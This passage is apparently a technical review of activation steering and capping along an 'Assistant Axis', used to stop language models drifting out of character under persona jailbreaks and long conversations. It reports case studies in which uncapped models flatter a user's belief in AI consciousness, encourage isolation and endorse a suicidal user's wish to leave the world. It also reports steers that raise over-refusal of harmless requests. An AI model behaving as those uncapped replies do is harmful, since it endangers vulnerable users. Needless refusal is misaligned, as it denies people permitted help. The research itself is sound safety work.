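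A result at one strength gives only limited information about others. Xu and colleagues found a near-linear range at small strengths, which makes it reasonable to interpolate between two nearby settings that both work, but not to extrapolate to larger ones. A strength should also be shown to work on both drifted and ordinary replies, because the same α moves them to different points along the axis.

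### When a constant push is reasonable

Computation is rarely a reason to avoid additive steering. *On representation steering* estimates that adding one vector increases the computation of a typical 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.0002 percent. Xu and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, a list of constants that the layer adds to its output. A developer could therefore build the correction into the model's weights and would not need code to intercept activations.

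Adding the same vector to every token makes most sense when nearly every token needs correcting, which could happen if a fixed system prompt pulls the model away from its assistant character in every reply. It could also suit a product that does only bounded tasks and whose users would not miss a wider range of voices. The method is also a sensible first experiment on a new model, because it tests whether the direction has any effect before anyone calibrates a threshold. It is a poor fit for a general chat product, where most replies are normal and the drifted ones can be far from the threshold. A vector small enough to leave normal replies unaffected will correct only mild drift, and whether it does so over many turns needs a separate test.

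To choose α, a developer can start by expressing it as a fraction of the average activation length, measured on conversations in the product's languages and with its system prompt. The layer search described above then gives a rough setting, and a finer sweep should test strengths on both sides of it. The developer should also read some of the replies at each strength because, as Hewitt's result shows, a harmfulness score can improve while the model turns into something unintended.

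*Playing Devil's Advocate* adds two useful precautions. It chose the steering strength on half of its questions and fixed it before testing on the other half, because choosing it on the test questions would inflate the results. Repeating the split put some tuning questions into the test, but 85 to 88 percent of the test questions were still new. It also steered with ten random vectors at each strength to show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the activations at all.

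But their selection rule is a poor one for holding a character steady. They picked the strength at which the result differed most from that of the random vectors, and they did not exclude settings they had flagged as degraded. It is better to reject every strength that fails a fixed minimum on ordinary tasks, then choose the smallest remaining one that brings drifted replies to an acceptable level. If no strength passes both tests, no single value of α will work, because each is either too weak for the drifted replies or too strong for the normal ones.

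## Capping the projection at a threshold

When every fixed strength is either too weak for drifted replies or too strong for normal ones, the size of the push has to vary from token to token. Activation capping does this with a single rule. At a chosen layer, the code replaces each token's activation h with

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on the unit vector v, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the difference ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is positive, the minimum is 0 and h stays as it was. If the projection is below τ, the difference is negative, and subtracting it moves h toward the assistant by exactly the missing amount. Writing p for the projection, the same rule is

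h' = h + max(τ − p, 0) · v

In the three-token example with a threshold of 8, capping adds nothing to the token at 12, 1 to the token at 7 and 6 to the token at 2, so the projections become 12, 8 and 8. Capping adds 7 units in total, while additive steering would add 18, because it would need a strength of 6 on all three tokens to bring the lowest one up to 8.

Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on the projection along this axis. Lu and colleagues note that replacing min with max gives an upper limit, which would suit a direction where the problem is too much of something, such as flattery.

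### Why this is the smallest sufficient change

The cap makes the smallest change to h that brings its projection p on v to at least τ. Any change to h consists of a part along v, of size c, and a part u at right angles to v. Because u doesn't affect the projection, the new projection is p + c, so c must be at least τ − p. The length of the change is √(c² + |u|²), so if p is below τ, the change is smallest when u is zero and c equals τ − p. If p is already at or above τ, no change is needed.

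The cap doesn't change the part of an activation at right angles to v, as two tokens from the toy model show. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7 on v = (0.6, 0.8), and (−2, 4) has a projection of 2. The cap moves them to (5.6, 5.8) and (1.6, 8.8). Both now have a projection of 8, but they are still different points because their coordinates on the direction at right angles to v are still 1 and −4.

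"Smallest" here refers to the length of the change in the activation. The change in the words may not be the smallest, since later layers may react more strongly to a short move in one direction than to a long move in another. The cap also discards some information, because every token below the threshold ends up exactly on it, and later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish small drifts from large ones.

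The rule only works if v has length one. The raw English axis that Yoo and colleagues measured in Qwen has length 23.2, so using it for both the projection and the correction would make the correction too large by a factor of 23.2 squared, or about 540.

### A lower limit and a fixed value

Lu and colleagues also call their method clamping, but the word has another meaning in the field. In Anthropic's 2024 work with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into a large set of learned features, clamping a feature meant setting it to a chosen value regardless of its original value. Clamping the projection to 8 in this sense would change 12, 7 and 2 all to 8. The token at 12, which needed no correction, would drop to the edge of the normal range.

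A fixed value is useful for studying what a feature does, because the experimenter wants the same strong signal at every token. When the goal is to hold a character steady, it has the same fault as additive steering: it also changes the activations at normal tokens.

Lu and colleagues describe capping as "a form of conditional steering", since the formula itself checks whether the projection is below the threshold. It checks each token separately. Capping therefore raises the projection of a token that dips below the threshold for some harmless reason, but does nothing to a worrying reply whose tokens all lie just above it.

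### How Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold

Each layer has its own axis and threshold, so a setting for the cap consists of a block of neighboring layers and a percentile of the calibration distribution. Lu and colleagues combined each of their four percentiles with blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 layers in Llama. They moved the center of the block through the network in steps of two layers for Qwen and four for Llama.

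They scored the settings on one test of harm and four of general ability, with the cap acting on every token.

| Test | What it measures | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-based jailbreaks | How often the model gives a harmful reply | 1,100 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

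They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping could weaken a model's "soft skills".

For each setting, they computed the percentage change from the uncapped model on every test and added up the four changes in ability. They then looked for the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both harm and ability. As an invented example, suppose one setting cuts harmful replies by 60 percent with no loss of ability, another cuts them by 50 percent and lowers ability by 1 percent, and a third cuts them by 75 percent and lowers ability by 5 percent. The second setting is off the frontier because the first beats it on both counts. The other two are on it, and the choice between them depends on how much ability the developer will give up.

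Lu and colleagues chose to cap 8 layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71 of 80), with the threshold at the 25th percentile in both. Both blocks start about 70 percent of the way through the network, well after the middle layer where they measured drift and tried additive steering. They report no capping results for Gemma, the third model in their study.

The search has two weaknesses. Adding up the four changes lets a gain on one test hide a loss on another, so a model that improved by 3 percent in mathematics and lost 3 percent in emotional intelligence would look unchanged. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the setting on the same jailbreaks and benchmark problems used to report its results, since they describe no held-out set. The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so the cap would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts. Choosing the setting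 on some questions and reporting results on the rest, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* did, would avoid most of this problem.

### Why one layer was not enough

Lu and colleagues found it "necessary to apply activation capping at multiple layers simultaneously to observe useful effects". They do not explain why. The narrowest blocks in their sweep were 4 layers in Qwen and 8 in Llama, so there are no published numbers for a cap at one layer.

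Capping is probably applied at several layers because a later layer can lower the projection again. A cap at one layer raises a drifted token's projection exactly to the threshold but leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged, including whatever else in the activation marks the conversation as intimate or strange. The next layer computes its output from this activation and those of earlier tokens, and adding that output may reduce the projection. In the example, the cap at layer 46 raises a token's projection from 2 to 8, and layer 47 might then lower it to 5. A second cap at layer 47 brings it back to 8, and the caps at later layers in the block work the same way.

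This would also explain why additive steering did work at a single layer. Its strength is free to overshoot. A push of 10 takes the same token from 2 to 12, and after a loss of 3 it is still at 9. A cap never leaves such a reserve. (Some rules for conditional steering do push past the threshold.)

Another possible explanation is that each layer in the block produces part of the character's behavior and needs a corrected activation as input to do so correctly. Capping a single layer and recording the projection at later layers could separate the two explanations. If the projection falls back below the threshold, the first explanation is probably right. If it stays near the threshold and the model still plays the companion or the criminal, the second is more likely.

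The proof that the cap makes the smallest sufficient change applies to each layer separately. Eight small corrections in a row may not be the smallest total change that keeps the model in character, and nobody has compared them with a single larger correction at a well-chosen layer.

### What the cap did to jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues report that, at the chosen settings, the cap cut the rate of harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent. Anthropic's summary of the same work gives the reduction as "roughly 50%". Neither text gives separate rates for Qwen and Llama.

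Both figures are relative reductions. If the unsteered rates matched those in the additive-steering experiment, which used the same dataset, a 60 percent cut would leave about 26 to 35 percent of replies harmful, and a 50 percent cut about 33 to 44 percent. Without a jailbreak, the rate was below 5 percent. The cap makes these jailbreaks much less reliable but doesn't come close to restoring the model's normal refusals.

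A lower rate of harmful replies also doesn't show what the model wrote instead. The judge model for the jailbreak tests sorted replies into categories that include refusals, nonsense, answers to some other question and answers too vague to use. A cap that made the model incoherent would score well if harm were the only measure. The benchmarks are the main evidence that this didn't happen, because an incoherent model would do badly on them.

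Lu and colleagues report no loss of performance on those benchmarks at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores in both models. They plot the scores for IFEval, MMLU Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench with and without the cap as pairs of bars of similar height. The text gives no figures for them, so a reader who needs the size of the change will have to rerun the tests.

The sample sizes limit how small a loss the tests can detect. If a model solves 80 percent of 541 IFEval problems, its score has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Using the same problems with and without the cap cancels part of this noise, but a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed, and the slight improvements may also be noise. EQ-Bench, which tests the skills most likely to suffer, has by far the fewest problems of the four benchmarks.

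The software used to run the model matters at about the same scale. For an appendix on capping along the first principal component, Lu and colleagues switched from the Transformers library to vLLM, a faster program for running models, and got scores that were consistently 2 to 3 percent worse. They attribute the larger losses in that appendix partly to the switch. Changing the software can therefore change scores by more than the loss the cap is meant to avoid. A company that serves its model with a fast program like vLLM should measure the capped and uncapped versions on that program, not carry over a result from another.

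The appendices report scores for capping along both directions on the four benchmarks but, like the main text, omit additive steering. Anthropic says that constantly steering models "risks hurting their capabilities" and that capping was "similarly effective" against jailbreaks while preserving capabilities. The risk is plausible, given what happens to activations at high strengths, but the experiments do not measure it. A fair comparison would set the strength of additive steering so that it also removed 60 percent of the harmful replies, then test the steered and capped models on the same problems.

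### Four conversations with and without the cap

The headline figure comes from tests with jailbreaks, which push the model out of character with one explicit instruction. The evidence on gradual drift is mostly case studies. Lu and colleagues had a person or a frontier model play the user in conversations likely to go wrong, then reran each one with the same user messages and the cap applied at every token.

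In one of the four, a jailbreak, the opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection dropped as the model began to give unethical advice. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background and Qwen had to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after enough of these it was back in the assistant's range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. The cap removed the initial drop. Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the harmful questions or steered them toward legal alternatives.

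By the time of the passport question, the uncapped model's projection was within the normal range, yet the model still went along with the request half the time. So keeping the projection in that range makes a harmful answer less likely but does not rule it out. The jailbreak was still in the transcript and presumably still influenced the model.

In another conversation, a user tried to convince Qwen that it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the projection fell as the user kept rejecting the hedges. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real" and called them a pioneer. The capped model did not encourage the delusion, nudged the user toward healthier behavior, and discussed AI consciousness in more measured terms. Lu and colleagues think this measured discussion is better than a flat denial that an AI could have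 experiences, and they object to the uncapped replies as flattery.

The other two conversations involved isolated users. In one, the user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as the one who would always listen, supported the idea of living off the grid, and promised to stay with the user forever. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the cap, it still offered emotional support but encouraged the user to connect with other people.

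In the other exchange, the user grew attached to Llama. The model began with a cautious statement about providing assistance and ended by claiming a special bond. By turn 16 the user wanted to talk to nobody else, and the uncapped model agreed that it should be just the two of them. When the user later expressed suicidal thoughts, the uncapped model endorsed leaving the world behind. The capped model recognized serious distress and gently suggested contact with other people. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped model's replies were the best possible response to someone at risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this exchange to illustrate capping.

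*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that capping handles "the slow drift that accumulates turn by turn", which training a model's character may not prevent. The regression on user messages suggested that drift arises anew at each turn more than it accumulates. The cap suits that case too, because it acts on every token of every turn, whether or not the previous turn was corrected.

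These results are somewhat stronger than they look because Lu and colleagues report measuring the projection at a middle layer, while the cap acts only on later layers. At a capped layer, the projection would have stayed above the threshold by construction. The cap cannot change the middle-layer activations of the token it is correcting, but it can change the words the model writes, which the early layers then process as part of the transcript. If the projection stays up at the middle layer, the transcript must sound more like the assistant. This benefit is real, though indirect, and it fits the earlier point that a corrected reply may help later ones.

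### The weakness of replaying the same user messages

Fixed user messages make the two versions of a conversation easy to compare, because the only difference at the start is the cap. They also hold constant the strongest known influence on the projection. But the user no longer reacts to the model, because each recorded message was a response to what the uncapped model had said. When Qwen hedges under the cap at turn 5, the replayed user goes on as if Qwen had agreed.

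Replaying the user's original messages could bias the result in either direction. A real user might take a kind suggestion to call a friend, and the conversation would never reach its worst point. The replay is then a harder test of the capped model than a real conversation would be. But a real user who believed in an awakened AI might also notice the new caution, accuse the model of holding back, and try a different approach. The replayed user can't do this, and such pressure drove the drift in the original conversation. The replayed user can also thank the model for things it never wrote, though Lu and colleagues found that the replays did not dramatically disrupt the flow of the conversation.

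Another problem is that Lu and colleagues picked conversations in which the uncapped model had behaved badly. Because a model's output is partly random, some of these conversations might have gone better on a second attempt without the cap. Replaying the same messages several times without the cap would show how often the bad behavior returns, but they mention repeated runs only for the passport question. They also checked the cap setting against the case studies before settling on it, so these conversations aren't an independent test of that setting. The conversations are still useful examples of what a cap can do in a long conversation.

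### Whether ordinary behavior stays the same

The benchmark results support only a narrow version of Anthropic's claim that capping leaves most behavior alone. At one setting per model, the cap caused no visible loss on four English-language tests of ability. Apart from EQ-Bench, these tests measure whether answers are correct, and a reply can become blander or less playful and still be correct. IFEval includes some prompts for fiction or a particular style, but it checks only instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. None of the four tests judges the quality of creative writing, although requests for a particular voice are among the ordinary requests that lower the projection most. The broker conversation is somewhat reassuring, since the capped Qwen still accepted the role.

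Capping several layers also raises the share of ordinary tokens altered. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the cap would leave the English default state unchanged, which is true of the average activation but not of the individual tokens scattered around it. If half of the ordinary tokens fell below the threshold at each of Qwen's eight capped layers, the share corrected at least once would be 50 percent if the same tokens fell below every time, and over 99 percent if the layers were independent. The true figure is likely to be in between.

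Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every position, so it also acts on the system prompt and the user's messages, although the axis and apparently the threshold come from the model's own replies. If tokens in users' messages normally have lower projections than tokens in replies, the cap would change how the model reads nearly every request, even when its own replies are normal. A developer could check this by comparing the two sets of tokens in ordinary conversations, or avoid the problem by capping only the tokens the model writes. Capping only those tokens might weaken the protection against jailbreaks, though, because jailbreaks arrive in the prompt.

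Anthropic set up a public demo with the website Neuronpedia that runs the default Llama 3.3 70B next to a capped copy. It includes prepared conversations on isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, as well as a free chat. Asking both copies for a comic poem in the free chat, for example, would give a rough idea of whether the cap dulls the writing, which the benchmarks do not measure.

### Drift the cap cannot reach

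The cap changes only a token's position along the axis. In the toy model, the default assistant's average is at (9, 10), and the drifted token at (−2, 4) is 12.5 units away from it. The cap moves the token to (1.6, 8.8), which is still 7.5 units away. The remaining offset is 5.4 units along the axis, because the threshold is lower than the assistant's average, and 5.2 units at right angles to it. A stricter threshold would reduce the offset along the axis but leave the perpendicular offset unchanged.

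Models with thousands of dimensions leave much more room for this kind of movement. Lu and colleagues needed 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70 percent of the variation among characters. In Qwen, the third component has caregivers, counselors and healers at one end and hackers, spies and saboteurs at the other. It is at right angles to the first component, which the Assistant Axis roughly follows. A model could therefore move some way from counselor toward saboteur while its projection on the axis barely changed. The cap would also treat the angel and the demon alike, because they lie equally far from the assistant.

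Capping does not address failures of the assistant character itself. A model can flatter a user or give bad advice in a professional voice, and its projection would be normal or even high. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single linear direction captures all of the assistant's character. They expect the model to represent parts of it nonlinearly, or in its weights without showing them in the activations, and capping one projection cannot act on those parts.

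The three models that Lu and colleagues tested are all dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. Many newer models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer uses a token's activation to choose a few of many smaller networks, called experts, to process it. The capping formula would work there without changes, but raising a projection slightly could switch a token from one expert to another, so a small correction could have a large and abrupt effect. None of the three models reasoned in writing before answering in these experiments. Qwen can, but Lu and colleagues turned this mode off.

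Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of notes to themselves before the reply, and those notes need not sound like an assistant talking to a user. A threshold calibrated on finished replies might therefore correct much of this text and disturb the reasoning. If the developer capped only the final reply, a model that had drifted in its notes would still have them in its context as it wrote the answer. The notes and the replies would at least need separate thresholds. Lu and colleagues recommend repeating their work on other systems, including reasoning and mixture-of-experts models.

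## Steering only when a detector fires

A cap uses one number, the token's projection, to decide both whether to act and how far to push. Conditional steering can separate the two decisions. A gate computes a value g from the activations or from the text of the conversation, and the code replaces each activation h with

h' = h + g · d

Here d is the correction. In the simplest case, g is 1 when the gate fires and 0 otherwise, though some gates produce values in between. In additive steering, g = 1 and d = αv always.

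Gates differ mainly in how much text they examine. A token gate tests a single activation and corrects that same one. A prompt gate tests everything the model has read before it begins a reply and makes one decision for the whole reply. A conversation gate tracks a measure of the model's behavior from turn to turn. A gate that examines more text is less likely to fire because of one odd token, but it tends to act later.

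### Token gates that push past the threshold

Capping corrects a token's activation only when its projection is below a threshold, and the correction shrinks to zero as the projection approaches the threshold. It therefore matters little which side of the threshold a borderline token falls on. But capping raises the projection only to the threshold, so if a later layer lowers it again, it falls back below.

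Two rules from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, provide that reserve. Both leave a token alone if its projection ρ on the unit direction v is at or above a boundary m. Below the boundary, Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the token to a fixed value s:

h' = h + (s − ρ) · v

The target s is μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of well-behaved replies, and α sets how far into the normal range the token should land. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection instead reflects the token across the boundary:

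h' = h + 2α(m − ρ) · v

At α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. The rules compare as follows for the three-token example, with a boundary of 8 and a target of 11.

| Rule | Projections afterwards | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12, 7, 2 | 0 |
| Additive, strength 6 | 18, 13, 8 | 18 |
| Cap at 8 | 12, 8, 8 | 7 |
| Target of 11 | 12, 11, 11 | 13 |
| Mirror at 8, α = 1 | 12, 9, 14 | 14 |

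The cap is equivalent to the target rule with s = m and to the mirror rule with α = 0.5.

Under the target rule, the correction jumps from zero to about 3 at the boundary. A token at 8.1 stays where it is, while a token at 7.9 moves to 11. If many ordinary tokens lie near the boundary, the target rule disturbs them far more than the cap does. The mirror rule avoids this jump, moving the token at 7.9 only to 8.1, but it reverses the order of the tokens it corrects. The worst token in the example ends up highest, at 14, slightly above the assistant's average of 13.4. If the boundary lies halfway between the averages of good and bad tokens, the mirror rule moves the average bad token exactly to the good average. A token that has drifted much further than the bad examples lands well above the normal range.

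Herbster and colleagues studied honesty and compassion rather than the assistant character as a whole. For each trait, they had the model answer 50 training scenarios under both a well-behaved and a malicious system prompt. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the flat surface that best separates two labeled groups, to the average activations of the good and bad replies. The regression gave them both the direction and the boundary.

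Both rules worked at a single layer, around layer 26 of 80 for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, and kept working in conversations of 5 to 10 turns. The cap needed 16 layers in the same model. The missing reserve may explain the difference, although the traits and layer depths also differed.

### One direction to detect and another to correct

A direction that detects a behavior well may not be the best one for steering it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of two averages as ways to find directions in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of averages was better for steering. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection.

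When a detector reads a later layer than the one being steered, such as layer 40 for steering at layer 20, the earlier layer has already run by the time the detector fires. The correction then has to wait for the next token, or the model has to process the same token again.

A "ReLU steer" keeps detection and correction at the same layer but gives each its own direction. ReLU is a function that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule is

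h' = h + α · ReLU(⟨w, h⟩ + b) · v

The vector w detects, the constant b sets the threshold, and v is the direction of the push. Setting w = −v, b = τ and α = 1 gives exactly the cap, and changing α to 2 gives the full mirror rule. In a ReLU steer, however, gradient descent fits w, b and v to training data.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained ReLU steers at all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B. Claude Opus 5 wrote the training text, about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained a second steer on similar text based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted its push from that of the first to remove whatever came from the style of the text. None of the training text contained a jailbreak, yet the difference steer raised the failure rate of multi-turn jailbreaks by about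 30 percentage points.

The steer also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja report average increases of 10 to 18 points for their difference steers, their difference adapters (a related method that changes the weights) and an ordinary refusal vector. They trained the ReLU steer three times, changing little more than the order of the documents. Compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, fell by 11, 20 and 32 points for the three versions. The version that refused most was also the most resistant to multi-turn attacks. Accuracy at calling software tools fell by 7 to 18 points from 78.3 percent without steering.

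The training objective may explain some of the side effects. It rewards a steer for helping the model predict the synthetic documents, and an extra term penalizes a gate that stays closed throughout a document, but no term penalizes a gate for opening on ordinary text. The ReLU steer's formula is therefore conditional, but its training does not teach it to recognize drift. A developer who wanted a drift gate of this form could add ordinary conversations to the training data and penalize any change to the model's replies in those conversations.

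One of Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments bears on long conversations. They put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak. The protection from a safety prompt faded as the gap grew, until the model did worse than with no prompt. The constitution steers, which act at every token, remained effective at every length.

### Gates on single neurons

All of the rules above push along a whole direction, which changes nearly every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which numbers to change. They call each coordinate of the activation a neuron and add two tests to an existing gate g:

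h' = h + α · g(h) · (r ⊙ q(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates. Both r and q are lists of ones and zeros, and a neuron's activation changes only if the neuron has a one in both.

The list r stays the same throughout. For each neuron, Fereidouni and colleagues calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that the neuron's value is higher on a random example of the unwanted behavior than on a random example of the wanted one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the neuron carries no information about the behavior. A neuron stays in the list if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

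The list q changes with each token. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to a neuron's values on unwanted examples and another to its values on wanted ones. They steer the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve.

They tested the method on toxic text in Gemma 3 4B. Without steering, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic. An earlier gate, which scales the push by a small classifier's output, reduced the share to 3.52 percent, and adding the neuron tests reduced it to 0.48 percent within the same limit on lost capability. With a simple on-off gate, adding the tests reduced the share less, from 3.70 to 2.14 percent. Most of the improvement came from q. In a second task, which was to suppress mentions of a concept such as "church", adding r alone to the on-off gate made the result worse in Gemma.

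If these tests were applied to a push along the Assistant Axis, the projection would rise by less than α whenever they excluded some neurons. The rise would be α times the sum of the squared coordinates of v for the remaining neurons. In the toy model, a push of 5 adds (3, 4). If the tests exclude the first neuron, the code adds only (0, 4), and the projection rises by 3.2. Raising it by the full 5 would require adding (0, 6.25), a longer change than the original push. The neuron tests change fewer numbers, while the cap makes the shortest change for a given rise in the projection. The toxicity results don't show which does less harm to a model's character.

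### Checking the prompt before the reply

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known conditional method, conditional activation steering (CAST). CAST uses a condition vector to recognize a kind of prompt and a separate behavior vector to change the reply.

1. Compute the behavior vector. The version in *PatchBench* (2026) pairs 100 harmless prompts with endings that refuse or comply, and extracts the main direction of difference between the two.
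2. Compute the condition vector in the same way from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, using the activations of all their tokens.
3. Choose a layer for the test, a threshold, and the side of the threshold on which the gate fires. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a search over the first 15 layers for the combination with the highest F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.
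4. While the model reads a prompt, calculate the cosine similarity between its activation and the condition vector.
5. If the similarity falls on the firing side, add the behavior vector at the chosen layers for every token of the reply. Otherwise leave the model alone.

The gate fires when the similarity is above the threshold in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) and below it in *AlphaSteer* (2025). Both can be right, because the search in step 3 picks the side. The timing of the test also varies. *C-ΔΘ* follows the original code and runs the test only while the model reads the prompt, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues treat CAST as a token gate that runs at every step of the reply. Results for "CAST" in different papers may therefore come from different gates.

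Lee and colleagues built the method for selective refusal. Adding a refusal vector to every reply makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so the method uses a condition vector to limit the effect to harmful ones. According to *Literature Review*, jeybird248's blog summary of the paper, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 90.7 percent of harmful prompts and 2.2 percent of harmless ones with this method.

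To use the method against persona drift, a developer could replace the behavior vector with the Assistant Axis and train the condition vector on messages that do and do not lead to drift. The gate would run at the start of every turn, when the model reads the whole transcript. Averaging over all tokens would then give the latest message too little weight, since a 100-token confession at the end of a 5,000-token conversation makes up only 2 percent of it. Averaging over only the latest message would avoid this, and Lu and colleagues predicted the projection from that same text.

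Cosine similarity also differs from projection in ignoring the size of an activation. In the toy model, the activations (8, 9) and (5, 5) have projections of 12 and 7 on the axis, so a cap at 8 leaves the first alone and corrects the second. Their cosine similarities with the axis are 0.997 and 0.990, so a cosine gate would hardly distinguish them. Ignoring size is useful when it varies for irrelevant reasons, as it does between languages, but it loses information when a small projection is itself the sign of drift.

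When its gate fires, CAST adds a fixed vector throughout the reply, so it has the problems of additive steering in every reply it steers. A developer could keep the prompt gate but apply a cap instead of adding a vector.

### The lag between detecting and correcting

A conversation gate that measures finished replies can only correct the next reply. Suppose that, without steering, the six replies in a conversation would have average projections of 12, 12, 5, 5, 12 and 12, and the gate fires below 8. The gate measures reply 3 and steers reply 4, then measures reply 4 and steers reply 5, so reply 3 reaches the user uncorrected and reply 5 is steered unnecessarily.

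This lag is more serious because the regression on user messages suggests that each message largely sets the projection of the reply that follows, rather than drift building up slowly. If so, the previous reply is informative only to the extent that the new message resembles the old one. A gate that examines the new message can act in time. Since the regression used only the user's message, even a detector outside the model could do part of the job before the model starts its reply.

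Averaging over several turns makes a gate steadier but lengthens the lag. Suppose the projection drops from 12 to 5 and stays there, and the gate uses the average of the last three replies. After one drifted reply the average is 9.7, still above the threshold of 8, and after two it is 7.3. The correction therefore starts with the third drifted reply, and it continues for two replies after the conversation returns to normal.

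A second problem arises if the gate measures activations after the correction. The corrected reply looks normal, the gate switches off, and the next reply drifts again. In a long stretch of drift, every other reply could go out uncorrected. The code should measure the projection before adding the correction, or at an earlier layer. Even then, a corrected reply may raise later projections and switch the gate off, because it becomes part of the transcript. Keeping the gate on for a few turns after it fires would reduce the switching, but would also steer some normal replies.

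The developer could also test each finished reply and, if it fails, have the model write it again with steering. This removes the lag, but the user waits longer for every flagged reply and cannot watch the text appear as it is written. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest using monitoring more gradually, with the provider raising the steering strength for a user or session that keeps attempting jailbreaks.

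### Timing and content in reminders

Steering research has little evidence on whether triggered corrections work better than scheduled ones, but an experiment with prompts addresses the question. Leins, Haase and colleagues (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total out of 54. The total fell over time as the student became less recognizable.

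Leins and colleagues ran six conditions of 200 conversations each. Scheduled corrections came after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Triggered corrections came after any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by at least about 4.3 points, roughly the normal spread between conversations at the start. Each correction was either the full description of the student, a two-sentence reminder, or an instruction written by another model that had seen which symptoms had changed.

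| Condition | Typical number of corrections | Average score, first to last | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Scheduled reminder | 3 | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Triggered reminder | 5 | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Scheduled full description | 3 | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Triggered full description | 4 | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Triggered specific instruction | 3 | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

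The trigger gave no clear overall advantage. Its estimated benefit was 0.11 points per rating, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with a decline of 2.39 points per rating without any correction. Leins and colleagues call triggered correction "necessarily reactive", since the score must first fall far enough to cross the threshold. The trigger also fired at least about as often as the schedule, so it did not reduce the number of corrections. Almost every conversation drifted in this experiment, so there were few good replies for the trigger to leave unsteered. A trigger would be more useful in a chat product where most replies are normal.

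The content of the correction mattered much more, but the 87 percent figure warrants some caution. The model that wrote the specific instructions received scores on the same 18 symptoms used to measure the outcome, so its instructions could specify which measured behaviors the student should restore. Leins and colleagues also tested these instructions only with triggered timing.

The closest steering equivalent to a specific instruction would be a correction whose direction depends on how the reply has changed. A detector that could tell a saboteur from a mystic could trigger a different direction for each, which might correct drift that a cap misses. The reminder experiment does not show that this would work inside a model.

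The experiment also suggests that corrections wear off quickly. The scheduler showed each correction to the model for a single reply and then removed it from the conversation. Under the original schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between ratings without a correction and changed by less than 1 point with one. Part of this difference comes from an early drop, before any correction was possible. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier conclusion that correcting one reply does little to protect the next.

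### False alarms when drift is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if drift is uncommon. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 turns drift, and that the detector fires on 90 percent of drifted turns and 5 percent of normal ones. It then fires on 18 drifted turns and 49 normal ones, so only 27 percent of its 67 alarms are correct.

Test sets often hide this problem because they contain about as many positive cases as negative ones. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, built a gate that detects when a prompt concerns the shutdown of an AI process or other program. On 96 shutdown scenarios and 96 others, it caught 75 percent of the shutdown cases, and 90 percent of its alarms were correct. It raised false alarms on eight of the other scenarios, or 8.3 percent. At the same rates, if only 20 of 1,000 turns concerned shutdown,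 the gate would raise 15 correct alarms and about 82 false ones, so only 15 percent of its alarms would be correct.

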